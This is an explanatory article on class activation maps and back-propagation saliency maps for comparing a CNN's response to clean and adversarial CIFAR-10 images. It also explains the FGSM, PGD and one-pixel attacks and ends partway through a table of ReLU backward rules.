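# Class activation maps and back-propagation saliency maps for comparing a CNN's response to clean and adversarial images

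## Background: the classifier, CIFAR images and adversarial perturbations

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image classifier that takes the pixels of an image and outputs one score for each class. Class activation maps and back-propagation saliency maps show which parts of the image a score depends on. A class activation map is computed from a late layer of the network and is coarse, while a saliency map is computed by tracing the score back to the input and shows detail down to single pixels.

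Researchers often compute these maps for a clean image from a dataset and an adversarial example, which is the same image plus a small change chosen to make the network misclassify it. A person can barely tell the two apart, but the network may label the clean image "cat" and the adversarial example "dog", and the maps are supposed to help explain why.

Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a 2009 dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels, so attacks and maps take little compute. The small size also makes the maps hard to read, since a cat's whole head may be a dozen pixels across.

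### From pixels to a label

A CIFAR-10 image is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, so the network receives 3,072 numbers in all. In an 8-bit image file, each is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). Programmers usually divide these by 255 so that the network receives values between 0 and 1.

The first layer performs a convolution using a filter, a small block of weights that typically covers 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours, for a total of 27 weights. The layer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number under it, adds up the products plus a constant, and stores the sum. It then slides the filter along by a pixel and repeats this with the same weights. Birchfield (2026) points out in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes written mostly by an AI model, that if the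 image shifts by two pixels, the filter's responses therefore shift by two pixels as well. The grid of responses thus records where things are in the image, and any map made from a late layer relies on that.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinearity like this, two consecutive layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer, and adding depth would not help. The resulting grid is called a feature map. A layer with 32 filters produces 32 feature maps, and each filter in the next layer takes all 32 as input.

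Max pooling then shrinks each feature map by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 window. This reduces a 32 by 32 map to 16 by 16, and another round of convolution and pooling reduces it to 8 by 8. Designers often double the number of filters each time the grid's width and height halve. By the last convolutional layer, the cat image might be represented by 128 feature maps of 8 by 8 cells, which hold detailed information about what is present but only a rough indication of where. Each cell corresponds to a 4 by 4 block of the photograph and responds to a somewhat wider patch around it.

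A final linear layer turns all this into ten raw scores, the logits, one per class. Softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the cat logit is 4, the dog logit is 2 and the other eight are 0. The cat then gets a probability of 78%, the dog gets 11%, and the other eight classes share the rest. Now suppose an attack raises the dog logit to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. The cat's probability drops to 26% and the label flips to "dog", although the cat logit is still 4. Most of the maps explain a single logit, and the class it belongs to is called the target class. A map for "cat" could therefore, in principle, look the same before and after an attack that changed only the dog logit.

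### Gradients and back-propagation

The gradient of a network output, such as the cat logit, lists how fast that output would rise or fall if each input number increased by a tiny amount. For a CIFAR image, the gradient contains 3,072 of these sensitivities, some positive and some negative. They hold only for tiny changes, since a larger change can switch some ReLUs on or off and so alter the sensitivities.

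Back-propagation computes the derivatives for all 3,072 input numbers in one pass, by applying the chain rule from the output backwards. Estimating them by changing one number at a time would take 3,072 runs of the network. Birchfield describes the backward pass as using only two operations, multiplying by a layer's weights and multiplying by the slope of an activation function. The slope of a ReLU is 1 where its input was positive and 0 where it was negative, so the signal either passes through unchanged or stops.

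Training computes a loss $L$, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class $y$. It then uses the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights to shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, extends the gradient calculation back to the pixels, and changes the pixels in the direction that *raises* the loss. A basic saliency map also uses a gradient with respect to the pixels, but takes the gradient of a class score instead of the loss.

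The last two are close relatives. Working the chain rule through softmax gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \left(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\right)\nabla_x z_k$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The attacker's gradient is thus a mixture of the logits' gradients, with the correct class counted negatively and each rival counted in proportion to its probability. If cat and dog are the only serious candidates, it comes down to the dog gradient minus the cat gradient, times a constant. So an attack that follows this gradient works on the very sensitivities that a saliency map draws.

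### The perturbation and its budget

In their review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) define the attacker's task as finding an image $x'$ that gets a different prediction from a clean image $x$, while keeping the size of the difference, $\|x'-x\|$, below a limit $\epsilon$. The difference is called the adversarial perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is its budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs.

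A budget limits the size of a perturbation, which for CIFAR-10 is usually measured by the maximum norm, written $L_\infty$. This norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets all 3,072 numbers change at once, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps on the pixel scale, or about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can become any value from 112 to 128.

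The scale also needs stating, because papers variously write this budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031. If a program also divides the pixels by their standard deviation, the same budget becomes a larger number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported an early CIFAR-10 result with a budget of 0.1. Their network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. But they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so their 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range and can't be compared directly with 8/255.

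Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. The model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$, so adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w^\top\eta$. If the attacker gives every element of $\eta$ the size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up, and the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR image and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the increase is about $96m$. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, and with weights of roughly equal size it would typically shift the score by less than $2m$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, with their ReLUs and similar units, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

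### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies that idea to the loss of a real network:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then clips any values that fall outside the legal range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The attack adds a faint speckle over the whole image, including the background.

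*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM gives up attack strength for speed. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image for the whole step, though the gradient may have changed well before the end. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites tests on the much larger ImageNet dataset in which the error rate under FGSM stayed at around 63 to 69% for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32 on the pixel scale.

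Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats FGSM as its one-step case. With $x^t$ for the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ for the step size, the rule is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

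$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any image outside the budget to the nearest one inside it. For the maximum norm, this means clipping each pixel value to within the budget of its original value. Suppose the budget is 8, the step is 2 and a red value starts at 120. Four steps upward take it to 128, a fifth would take it to 130, and the projection puts it back at 128. If the gradient's sign later flips, the value goes down to 126. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart several times. The basic iterative method (BIM) is nearly the same attack, but it starts from the clean image.

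PGD's extra steps reduce accuracy far more than FGSM's single step. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence had 92.70% accuracy on clean images, 27.50% under FGSM and 0.82% under 20-step PGD. "The attacked image" is therefore an incomplete description when comparing maps, because FGSM and PGD produce different inputs from the same clean image, and the FGSM input may not have fooled the network.

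### Changing a few pixels a lot

The pixel attack limits how many pixels may change, often to just one, but not how much each may change. It therefore bounds $L_0$, the count of altered elements. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the one-pixel version as a black-box attack based on differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. Each candidate consists of a pixel position and a colour change. The search combines candidates into new ones, submits the altered images to the network, and keeps the candidates that lower the probability of the correct class most.

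Its success rates depend heavily on the set-up, and also on which images are counted. In the 2017 paper, changing one pixel could push 68.36% of the test images in the Kaggle edition of CIFAR-10 into at least one wrong class. On the original CIFAR-10, *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% for three networks. A follow-up, *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), allowed a few more pixels but made the search favour less visible changes, and reported success rates between 61.28% and 78.24% on three types of CIFAR-10 network. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts only images that the network had classified correctly beforehand. This seems the right rule for comparing maps as well, because otherwise the clean image may already be misclassified.

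According to the same paper, a network vulnerable to spread-out perturbations is not necessarily vulnerable to one-pixel changes, or vice versa. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73 in Euclidean length (the $L_2$ norm, with values on a 0 to 1 scale). Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 is a change of almost the same length, 1.74. But the first attack leaves a visible dot at a known location, while the second changes the whole image slightly, so there is little reason to expect both to disturb a map in the same way.

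### What changed inside?

The person who runs an attack knows the perturbation exactly, but that doesn't explain why the label changed. The clean and adversarial images look alike, and the slight difference between them becomes decisive somewhere between the pixels and the logits. If an image of a cat is now classified as a dog, the dog score may depend on the cat's face, the same region that supported "cat" in the clean image, or on a patch of carpet. Researchers use class activation maps and saliency maps to tell such cases apart.

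Aldahdooh and colleagues lay the evidence out in a row of six panels for each image, an arrangement that has become a common one:

1. the image itself, clean or attacked;
2. the output of one chosen layer, the 27th in their CIFAR classifier;
3. a heatmap from Grad-CAM, a kind of class activation map that uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer;
4. that heatmap laid over the image;
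5. a saliency map from back-propagation;
6. the product of the saliency map and the heatmap, or guided Grad-CAM, which is bright only where both are bright.

The comparison places a row of panels for the clean image above a row for its attacked copy. Unlike the second panel, the heatmap and the saliency map require a target class, so the two rows can differ simply because one uses "cat" as the target and the other uses "dog". The overlay and the product combine the other panels for the viewer's convenience and add no new measurement.

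Writers on these maps often say, as a figure of speech, that a network "attends to" or "looks at" a bright region. Birchfield, for example, writes of pixels that the network is "looking at" and of "gradient attention". In the technical sense, attention is a type of layer, central to transformers, that computes how much each part of the input should contribute to each other part while the network runs. The CNN described here has no such layer. Its heatmap and saliency map come from a separate calculation on activations and gradients, and a bright region means that this calculation gave large values there.

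## How class activation maps are computed

A class activation map is a weighted sum of the feature maps that one convolutional layer produces for an image. Each feature map shows where the layer detected a certain pattern, and each weight sets how much that pattern counts for or against the target class. Class activation methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. CAM, the oldest, uses weights from the network's final layer, which gives its map an exact relation to the logit.

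### CAM: spreading a logit over the grid

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM to locate objects with a network trained on image labels alone, without boxes around the objects. They drew boxes around the bright parts of the maps and got an error rate of 37.1% on ImageNet's localisation test, with five guesses allowed per image. AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes, had an error rate of 34.2%.

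CAM needs a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with one number, its average over all positions. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and the grid has $Z$ cells, the average is

$$F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The linear layer multiplies each average by a weight $w^c_k$, adds up the products and adds a bias $b_c$, which gives the logit $z_c$ for class $c$. Since pooling and weighting are both sums, they can trade places:

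$$z_c = \sum_k w^c_k F^k + b_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big) + b_c$$

The part in brackets is the class activation map, $M_c(i,j)$. It has one value per cell, and the logit is the average of these values plus the bias. Positive values raise the logit and negative values lower it. The map can't show the bias, which isn't tied to any position. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little to no effect on accuracy, and they wrote the pooling as a sum instead of an average. The values in their map therefore add up to the logit, but the map is bright in the same places.

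A network with two feature maps, a 2 by 2 grid, two classes and no bias is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the first feature map responds to pointed ears and the second to long snouts. A clean photograph of a cat has ears in the top left and something faintly snout-like in the bottom right, perhaps a fold in the carpet:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

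The weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, and the weights for "dog" are −1 and 2. The two feature maps average 1 and 0.5, so the cat logit is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the dog logit is −1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0. Softmax gives the cat 82%. The two class activation maps are

$$M_{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_{\text{dog}}=\begin{pmatrix}-4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and their averages are 1.5 and 0, as they should be. The dog map also contains something that the dog logit hides. A logit of 0 could mean that the image has nothing to do with dogs, but here it means that the carpet added as much as the ears took away. An attack could raise the dog logit by strengthening the snout response or by weakening the ear response, and each route would leave a different map.

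Maps for different target classes can also differ on a real photograph. Zhou and colleagues computed maps for their network's five highest-ranked classes for a picture of a domed building. The map for "dome" was bright on the round upper part, and the map for "palace" was bright on the flat part below.

CAM's drawback is that it requires a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer, pooling and a linear layer, then retrained the networks. VGG's classification error on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%. A map from the modified network also explains only that network, not the original. ResNets, including the versions that researchers use on CIFAR,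 already have the required layers, so they need no changes.

### Grad-CAM: weights from gradients

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the architectural requirement by computing the weights with back-propagation. The steps below use the same cat photograph, with "cat" as the target class.

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and the logit of the target class.
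2. Back-propagate from that logit to the feature maps. This gives a gradient $\partial z_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell of every feature map. In the example it is 0.5 in all four cells of the first feature map and −0.25 in all four cells of the second, because the pooling passes a quarter of each weight to each cell.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over its positions, to get one weight per channel: $\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\partial z_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$. The weights are 0.5 and −0.25.
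4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them up. The result has 2 in the top left and −0.5 in the bottom right.
5. Apply a ReLU, which sets the −0.5 to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

Steps 4 and 5 make up the usual formula:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

In CAM's own architecture the gradient is $w^c_k/Z$ at every position, so the averaging in step 3 changes nothing and

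$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M_c)$$

Grad-CAM equals CAM except for a constant factor and the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this in an appendix and note that rescaling the map for display removes the constant.

The ReLU replaces the −2 in the cat map and the −4 in the dog map with zero, so the maps no longer average to their logits. The average of $M_{\text{cat}}$ rises from 1.5 to 2, and that of $M_{\text{dog}}$ rises from 0 to 1. Rescaling then removes the difference in strength between the maps. Each ends up with a single cell at full brightness, so the maps don't show that cat has 82% of the probability and dog has 18%.

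Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the target class's score. Without it, their top-1 localisation error on ImageNet rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that the ReLU helps locate objects, but someone studying an attack may also want the evidence against a class. To show that evidence, the same paper reverses the sign of the gradients before step 3 and calls the result a counterfactual explanation. For the cat photograph, this darkens the ears and brightens the carpet in the map, because the carpet lowers the cat logit.

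Grad-CAM needs no retraining, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. On an unmodified VGG-16, its localisation error was 56.51%, slightly lower than the 57.20% for CAM on the rebuilt version. The unmodified network also had a lower classification error, at 30.38% compared with 33.40%.

A program should start the backward pass from the logit, as Selvaraju and colleagues do, not the probability. The gradient of a probability, like the attacker's gradient of the loss, also depends on the other classes' logits. With only two classes, it is the cat gradient minus the dog gradient, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the cat's probability. The resulting map shows which parts of the image favor cat over dog. This may be useful, but it isn't comparable with a map for the cat logit alone. The factor $p(1-p)$ also gets very small when the network is confident, as it often is on attacked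 images.

### HiResCAM: keeping the gradient of each cell

Averaging the gradients does no harm when all positions share one weight, as they do after global average pooling. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, and then the average can mislead. Take a single feature map with 4 in the top left and 4 in the bottom right, and a fully connected layer that gives those cells the weights 3 and −1 for "cat" and the other two cells 0. The top left adds 12 to the cat logit and the bottom right subtracts 4. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and produces

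$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right is as bright as the top left, although it lowered the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the fault to this step. Whatever the gradients are, Grad-CAM can only stretch a whole feature map or flip its sign. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

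$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}}(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

For the example this gives 12 and −4, the two cells' exact contributions to the logit. Draelos and Carin prove that the values equal the contributions at the last convolutional layer of any network where that layer is followed by one fully connected layer. The proof doesn't cover earlier layers or networks with several fully connected layers. In their experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of everyday objects and scenes, Grad-CAM's maps were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's.

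HiResCAM also provably equals CAM, up to a constant, in CAM's architecture. A CIFAR ResNet has this architecture, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map at its last convolutional layer, up to a constant and before the ReLU. The choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM matters for networks that end in fully connected layers and for maps taken from earlier layers.

### Grad-CAM++: small objects and positive gradients

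Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM often misses some of the dogs in a photograph of several, and may highlight only part of a single animal's body. They explain this with a hypothetical network in which three feature maps respond to an object in 15, 4 and 2 of 80 cells. If the gradient is 1 wherever a feature map is active and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smaller responses fade from the heatmap only because they cover fewer cells.

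Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} a^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

The coefficients $a^{kc}_{ij}$ come from second and third derivatives of the class score $Y^c$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take $Y^c$ to be the exponential of the logit, which keeps these derivatives easy to compute. If the layers above contain only linear steps and ReLUs, and $g$ is the gradient of the logit at a cell, the coefficient simplifies to

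$$a^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}$$

wherever $g$ is not zero. In the 80-cell example, this makes the three weights proportional to 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4. The largest is now 1.8 times the smallest, compared with 7.5 times under Grad-CAM.

In real networks the gain may be slight. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the elaborate coefficients of Grad-CAM++ add nothing to the simpler step of dropping negative gradients. Judging by the formula, this could happen when $g$ times the sum of the activations is small compared with 2, because every coefficient is then close to one half. The paper also reports that some programs compute the positive-gradient version but call it "Grad-CAM", so two papers that report Grad-CAM heatmaps may have used different methods.

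Dropping negative gradients before the sum can give a different result from applying a ReLU after it. Suppose the ear response of 4 and the snout response of 2 fell in the same cell of the cat photograph. CAM would give that cell 8 − 2 = 6 for "cat", whereas a positive-gradient method would count only the 8. If an attack then strengthened the snout response, CAM's value would fall but the positive-gradient value would not change. Positive-gradient maps can therefore miss an attack that works by adding evidence against the true class. They also don't fix the averaging problem, since Grad-CAM++ still gives both corners the same brightness in the fully connected example.

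### LayerCAM: maps from earlier layers

Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's localisation in VGG-16 and AlexNet got progressively worse towards the shallow layers. They attributed this to the shallow layers' smaller receptive fields, the patches of the image to which a cell can respond, which restrict them to local features. Using a single weight per channel adds to the problem. An edge filter may respond to both a cat's ears and the skirting board, and the same weight applies to all of those edges even though only some matter for "cat".

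LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight, the positive part of its gradient:

$$L^c_{\text{LayerCAM}}(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

LayerCAM differs from HiResCAM only in the ReLUs, so in the fully connected example it keeps the 12 and discards the −4. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) describes LayerCAM as designed to extract meaningful features at shallow layers. Users typically combine maps from several depths. *VR-FuseNet* (2025), for example, applies LayerCAM to retinal photographs, where a coarse map from the last layer alone would blur the small regions that matter for a diagnosis.

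### Score-CAM: no gradients at all

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, replaced gradients with a test on the image itself. The method enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and uses it as a mask: the image stays visible where the feature map is strong and goes dark elsewhere. The network then classifies the masked image, and the score for the target class determines that feature map's weight. *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae* (2023) writes the weight as

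$$\alpha^c_k = f_c(X \circ H^k) - f_c(X_b)$$

where $X$ is the image, $H^k$ the mask, $\circ$ multiplication pixel by pixel, $f_c$ the network's output for class $c$, and $X_b$ a black image as the baseline. The weighted sum and the ReLU are the same as in Grad-CAM.

Score-CAM avoids gradients because they can be noisy or vanish in deep networks, and because they describe only the effect of tiny changes to the input. It measures the effect of a large change instead. This is slow, since a layer with 512 feature maps needs 512 masked runs for a single heatmap. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports that the enlarged masks also tend to make the heatmaps coarse. When the image has been attacked, a mask dims the perturbation along with the picture, so some masked copies may no longer fool the network. The weights would then describe the network's behaviour on images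 that are only partly attacked.

### The family in 2026

These are only a few of the existing variants. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers from 2016 onward that propose or analyse class activation mapping methods, leaving out the far larger number that only use one. Most of the methods still compute a weighted sum of feature maps and then apply a ReLU or a similar function. They differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they use, and how their inventors test the result.

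Most newer work no longer explains just one class score in one coarse layer. Some methods combine layers, some explain transformers, and some use large pretrained models to sharpen the outlines. Using a pretrained model is a problem when studying an attack, because the map then partly reflects that model instead of the classifier. Sharper maps are also not always better. Eshghi and colleagues warn that gradients get noisy in shallow layers and that high resolution can amplify this noise.

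Finer-CAM, one of the methods they cover, is particularly relevant to attacks that turn one class into another. It explains the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. For the cat photograph, with "dog" as the comparison, subtracting the two CAMs gives

$$M_{\text{cat}} - M_{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix}12&0\\0&-6\end{pmatrix}$$

which averages 1.5, the cat's lead over the dog. DiffGradCAM also works with differences between logits. Eigen-CAM goes the opposite way and uses no target class. It takes the main pattern that the feature maps have in common, so its map can't change merely because the researcher switched the target from "cat" to "dog", but it also can't separate the evidence for one from the evidence for the other.

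No method has proved best overall. In a comparison of several methods on one network and one dataset, Eshghi and colleagues note that newer methods were not consistently better than older ones, and across papers the layers, input sizes, thresholds and measures vary too much to rank the methods. They still recommend starting with Grad-CAM and its close relatives because these are the fastest and most convenient. Gradient-free methods have become faster, though. ReciproCAM, which alters the feature maps instead of the image, reportedly runs 148 times as fast as Score-CAM. For a CIFAR ResNet, plain CAM seems the sensible starting point, since it takes as little computation as Grad-CAM and its signed values add up to the logit.

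### From a coarse grid to a smooth overlay on CIFAR

These heatmaps start at the size of the layer's grid. Selvaraju and colleagues give the last convolutional grid of VGG-16 on ImageNet as 14 by 14. The input is usually 224 pixels wide, and each of the four pooling layers before the last convolution halves the width. The same four layers reduce a CIFAR image from 32 pixels wide to a 2 by 2 grid. Counting the halvings in other common networks gives the following sizes.

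| Network, with 32 by 32 input | Halvings | Last convolutional grid | Numbers in the heatmap | Pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage CIFAR ResNet, such as ResNet-20 or ResNet-56 | 2 | 8 by 8 | 64 | 4 by 4 |
| ResNet-18 as commonly adapted to CIFAR | 3 | 4 by 4 | 16 | 8 by 8 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 2 by 2 | 4 | 16 by 16 |
| ResNet-18 as built for ImageNet, unchanged | 5 | 1 by 1 | 1 | 32 by 32 |

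In the last row the heatmap is a single number, so the overlay is one flat colour. VGG-16 gives the same result if a program reads the feature maps after the fifth pooling layer instead of before it. Versions of these networks vary, so it is safest to print the grid size before interpreting a heatmap.

The overlay makes the map look more detailed than it is, because programs usually enlarge the small grid by bilinear interpolation. This method places each value at the centre of its cell and fills in the pixels between with weighted averages of the nearest values. If the worked example came from a CIFAR image, its rescaled cat map would have 1 in the top left and 0 in the other three cells. Interpolation turns this into a bright corner that fades to 0.5 halfway to the next cell's centre and to 0.25 in the middle of the image. The fade comes from the interpolation and would be the same for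 any image with these four values, though a viewer might mistake it for information about the cat's face.

Coarse grids are a problem even on larger images. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the later layers of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of 7 by 7. Its localisation error fell from 60.09% to 56.40%, although its classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their 14 by 14 maps missed bicycles, and suspected that the frames were too thin for the grid. On a CIFAR image, an 8 by 8 map can perhaps separate a cat's head from its body, while a 2 by 2 map can only highlight one quarter of the image more than another.

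Laying the grid over the image also assumes that each cell describes the pixels beneath it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls this "a huge leap of trust" but considers it reasonable, because convolutions keep information roughly in place. The assumption is less safe on CIFAR than on ImageNet. Each 3 by 3 filter widens the patch of the image that can influence a cell, and by the last layer of ResNet-20 the patch is 81 pixels across, more than twice the width of a CIFAR image. Every cell can therefore, in principle, respond to every pixel, though nearby pixels usually have more influence. A perturbation in the background can brighten a cell over the cat's face. HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't cover this problem, because it applies to the cells of the last grid and not to the pixels under them.

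The middle stage of a three-stage ResNet gives a finer map, with a 16 by 16 grid of 256 values instead of 64, but more layers lie between that map and the logit. CAM isn't available there because its weights apply only to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still work, but their values may no longer add up to the logit, and the two methods can give different maps.

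## How back-propagation saliency maps are computed

A saliency map gives every pixel its own value, so on CIFAR-10 it has 1,024 values where a ResNet's heatmap typically has 64. To compute one, a program continues Grad-CAM's backward pass past the last convolutional layer to the pixels. The oldest kind shows the plain gradient. Later kinds alter the backward pass or combine many gradients, mostly because plain gradient maps look noisy.

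### The plain gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, in which the size of a weight tells how strongly its input affects the class score. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ its logit behaves almost as if it were:

$$z_c(x) \approx z_c(x_0) + g^\top(x - x_0), \qquad g = \nabla_x z_c(x_0)$$

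The gradient $g$ now serves as the weights. If a pixel's gradient is large, a small change to that pixel changes the logit a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. They compute the map in four steps.

1. Run the image through the network and pick the logit of the target class.
2. Back-propagate from that logit to the input, which gives 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR image.
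3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of its three colour values.

As a formula, with $k$ running over red, green and blue,

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|$$

Suppose the derivatives of the cat logit at one pixel are 0.02 for red, −0.07 for green and 0.01 for blue. The map shows 0.07, the largest absolute value of the three. A viewer can't tell that this value came from green, or that more green would lower the cat logit. A program that keeps the signs and averages the channels would show −0.013 for the same pixel, which is close to zero.

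The values in a saliency map describe how a small change to each pixel would affect the logit, not how much the pixel contributed to it. A network can depend heavily on a region and still have a small gradient there. Unlike the values of a CAM, these values don't add up to the logit.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps locate objects. They gave a colour segmentation program the brightest and dimmest areas of each map as samples of object and background, then drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the error rate was 46.4% on ImageNet's 2013 localisation test, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained on bounding boxes. The maps clearly hold some information about location, but part of the result is due to the segmentation program, which they added because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object.

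### Three ways back through a ReLU

Deconvolution and guided back-propagation differ from the plain gradient only in how they treat the ReLUs.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the deconvolution method to show which pattern in an image had activated a given cell of a feature map. They set every other activation in the layer to zero and worked down to the pixels, repeating three operations. Unpooling puts each value back where max pooling had found its maximum, using positions ("switches") recorded in the forward pass. A ReLU then removes negative values, and a convolution with the layer's own filters, flipped, carries the signal to the layer below. Simonyan and colleagues showed that back-propagation uses the same unpooling and flipped filters and differs only in the ReLU step.

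Let $a$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and $R$ the signal that reaches the ReLU from the layer above in the backward pass. The plain gradient passes $R$ on if $a$ is positive. Deconvolution passes $R$ on if $R$ is positive, regardless of $a$. Guided back-propagation passes $R$ on only if both are positive.

In this example, the target class is "cat". Of four units in one layer, the ear and snout units are active, and the whisker and wheel units are not.

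| Unit | Forward input $a$ | Backward signal $R$ | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whisker | −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Snout | 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | −4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

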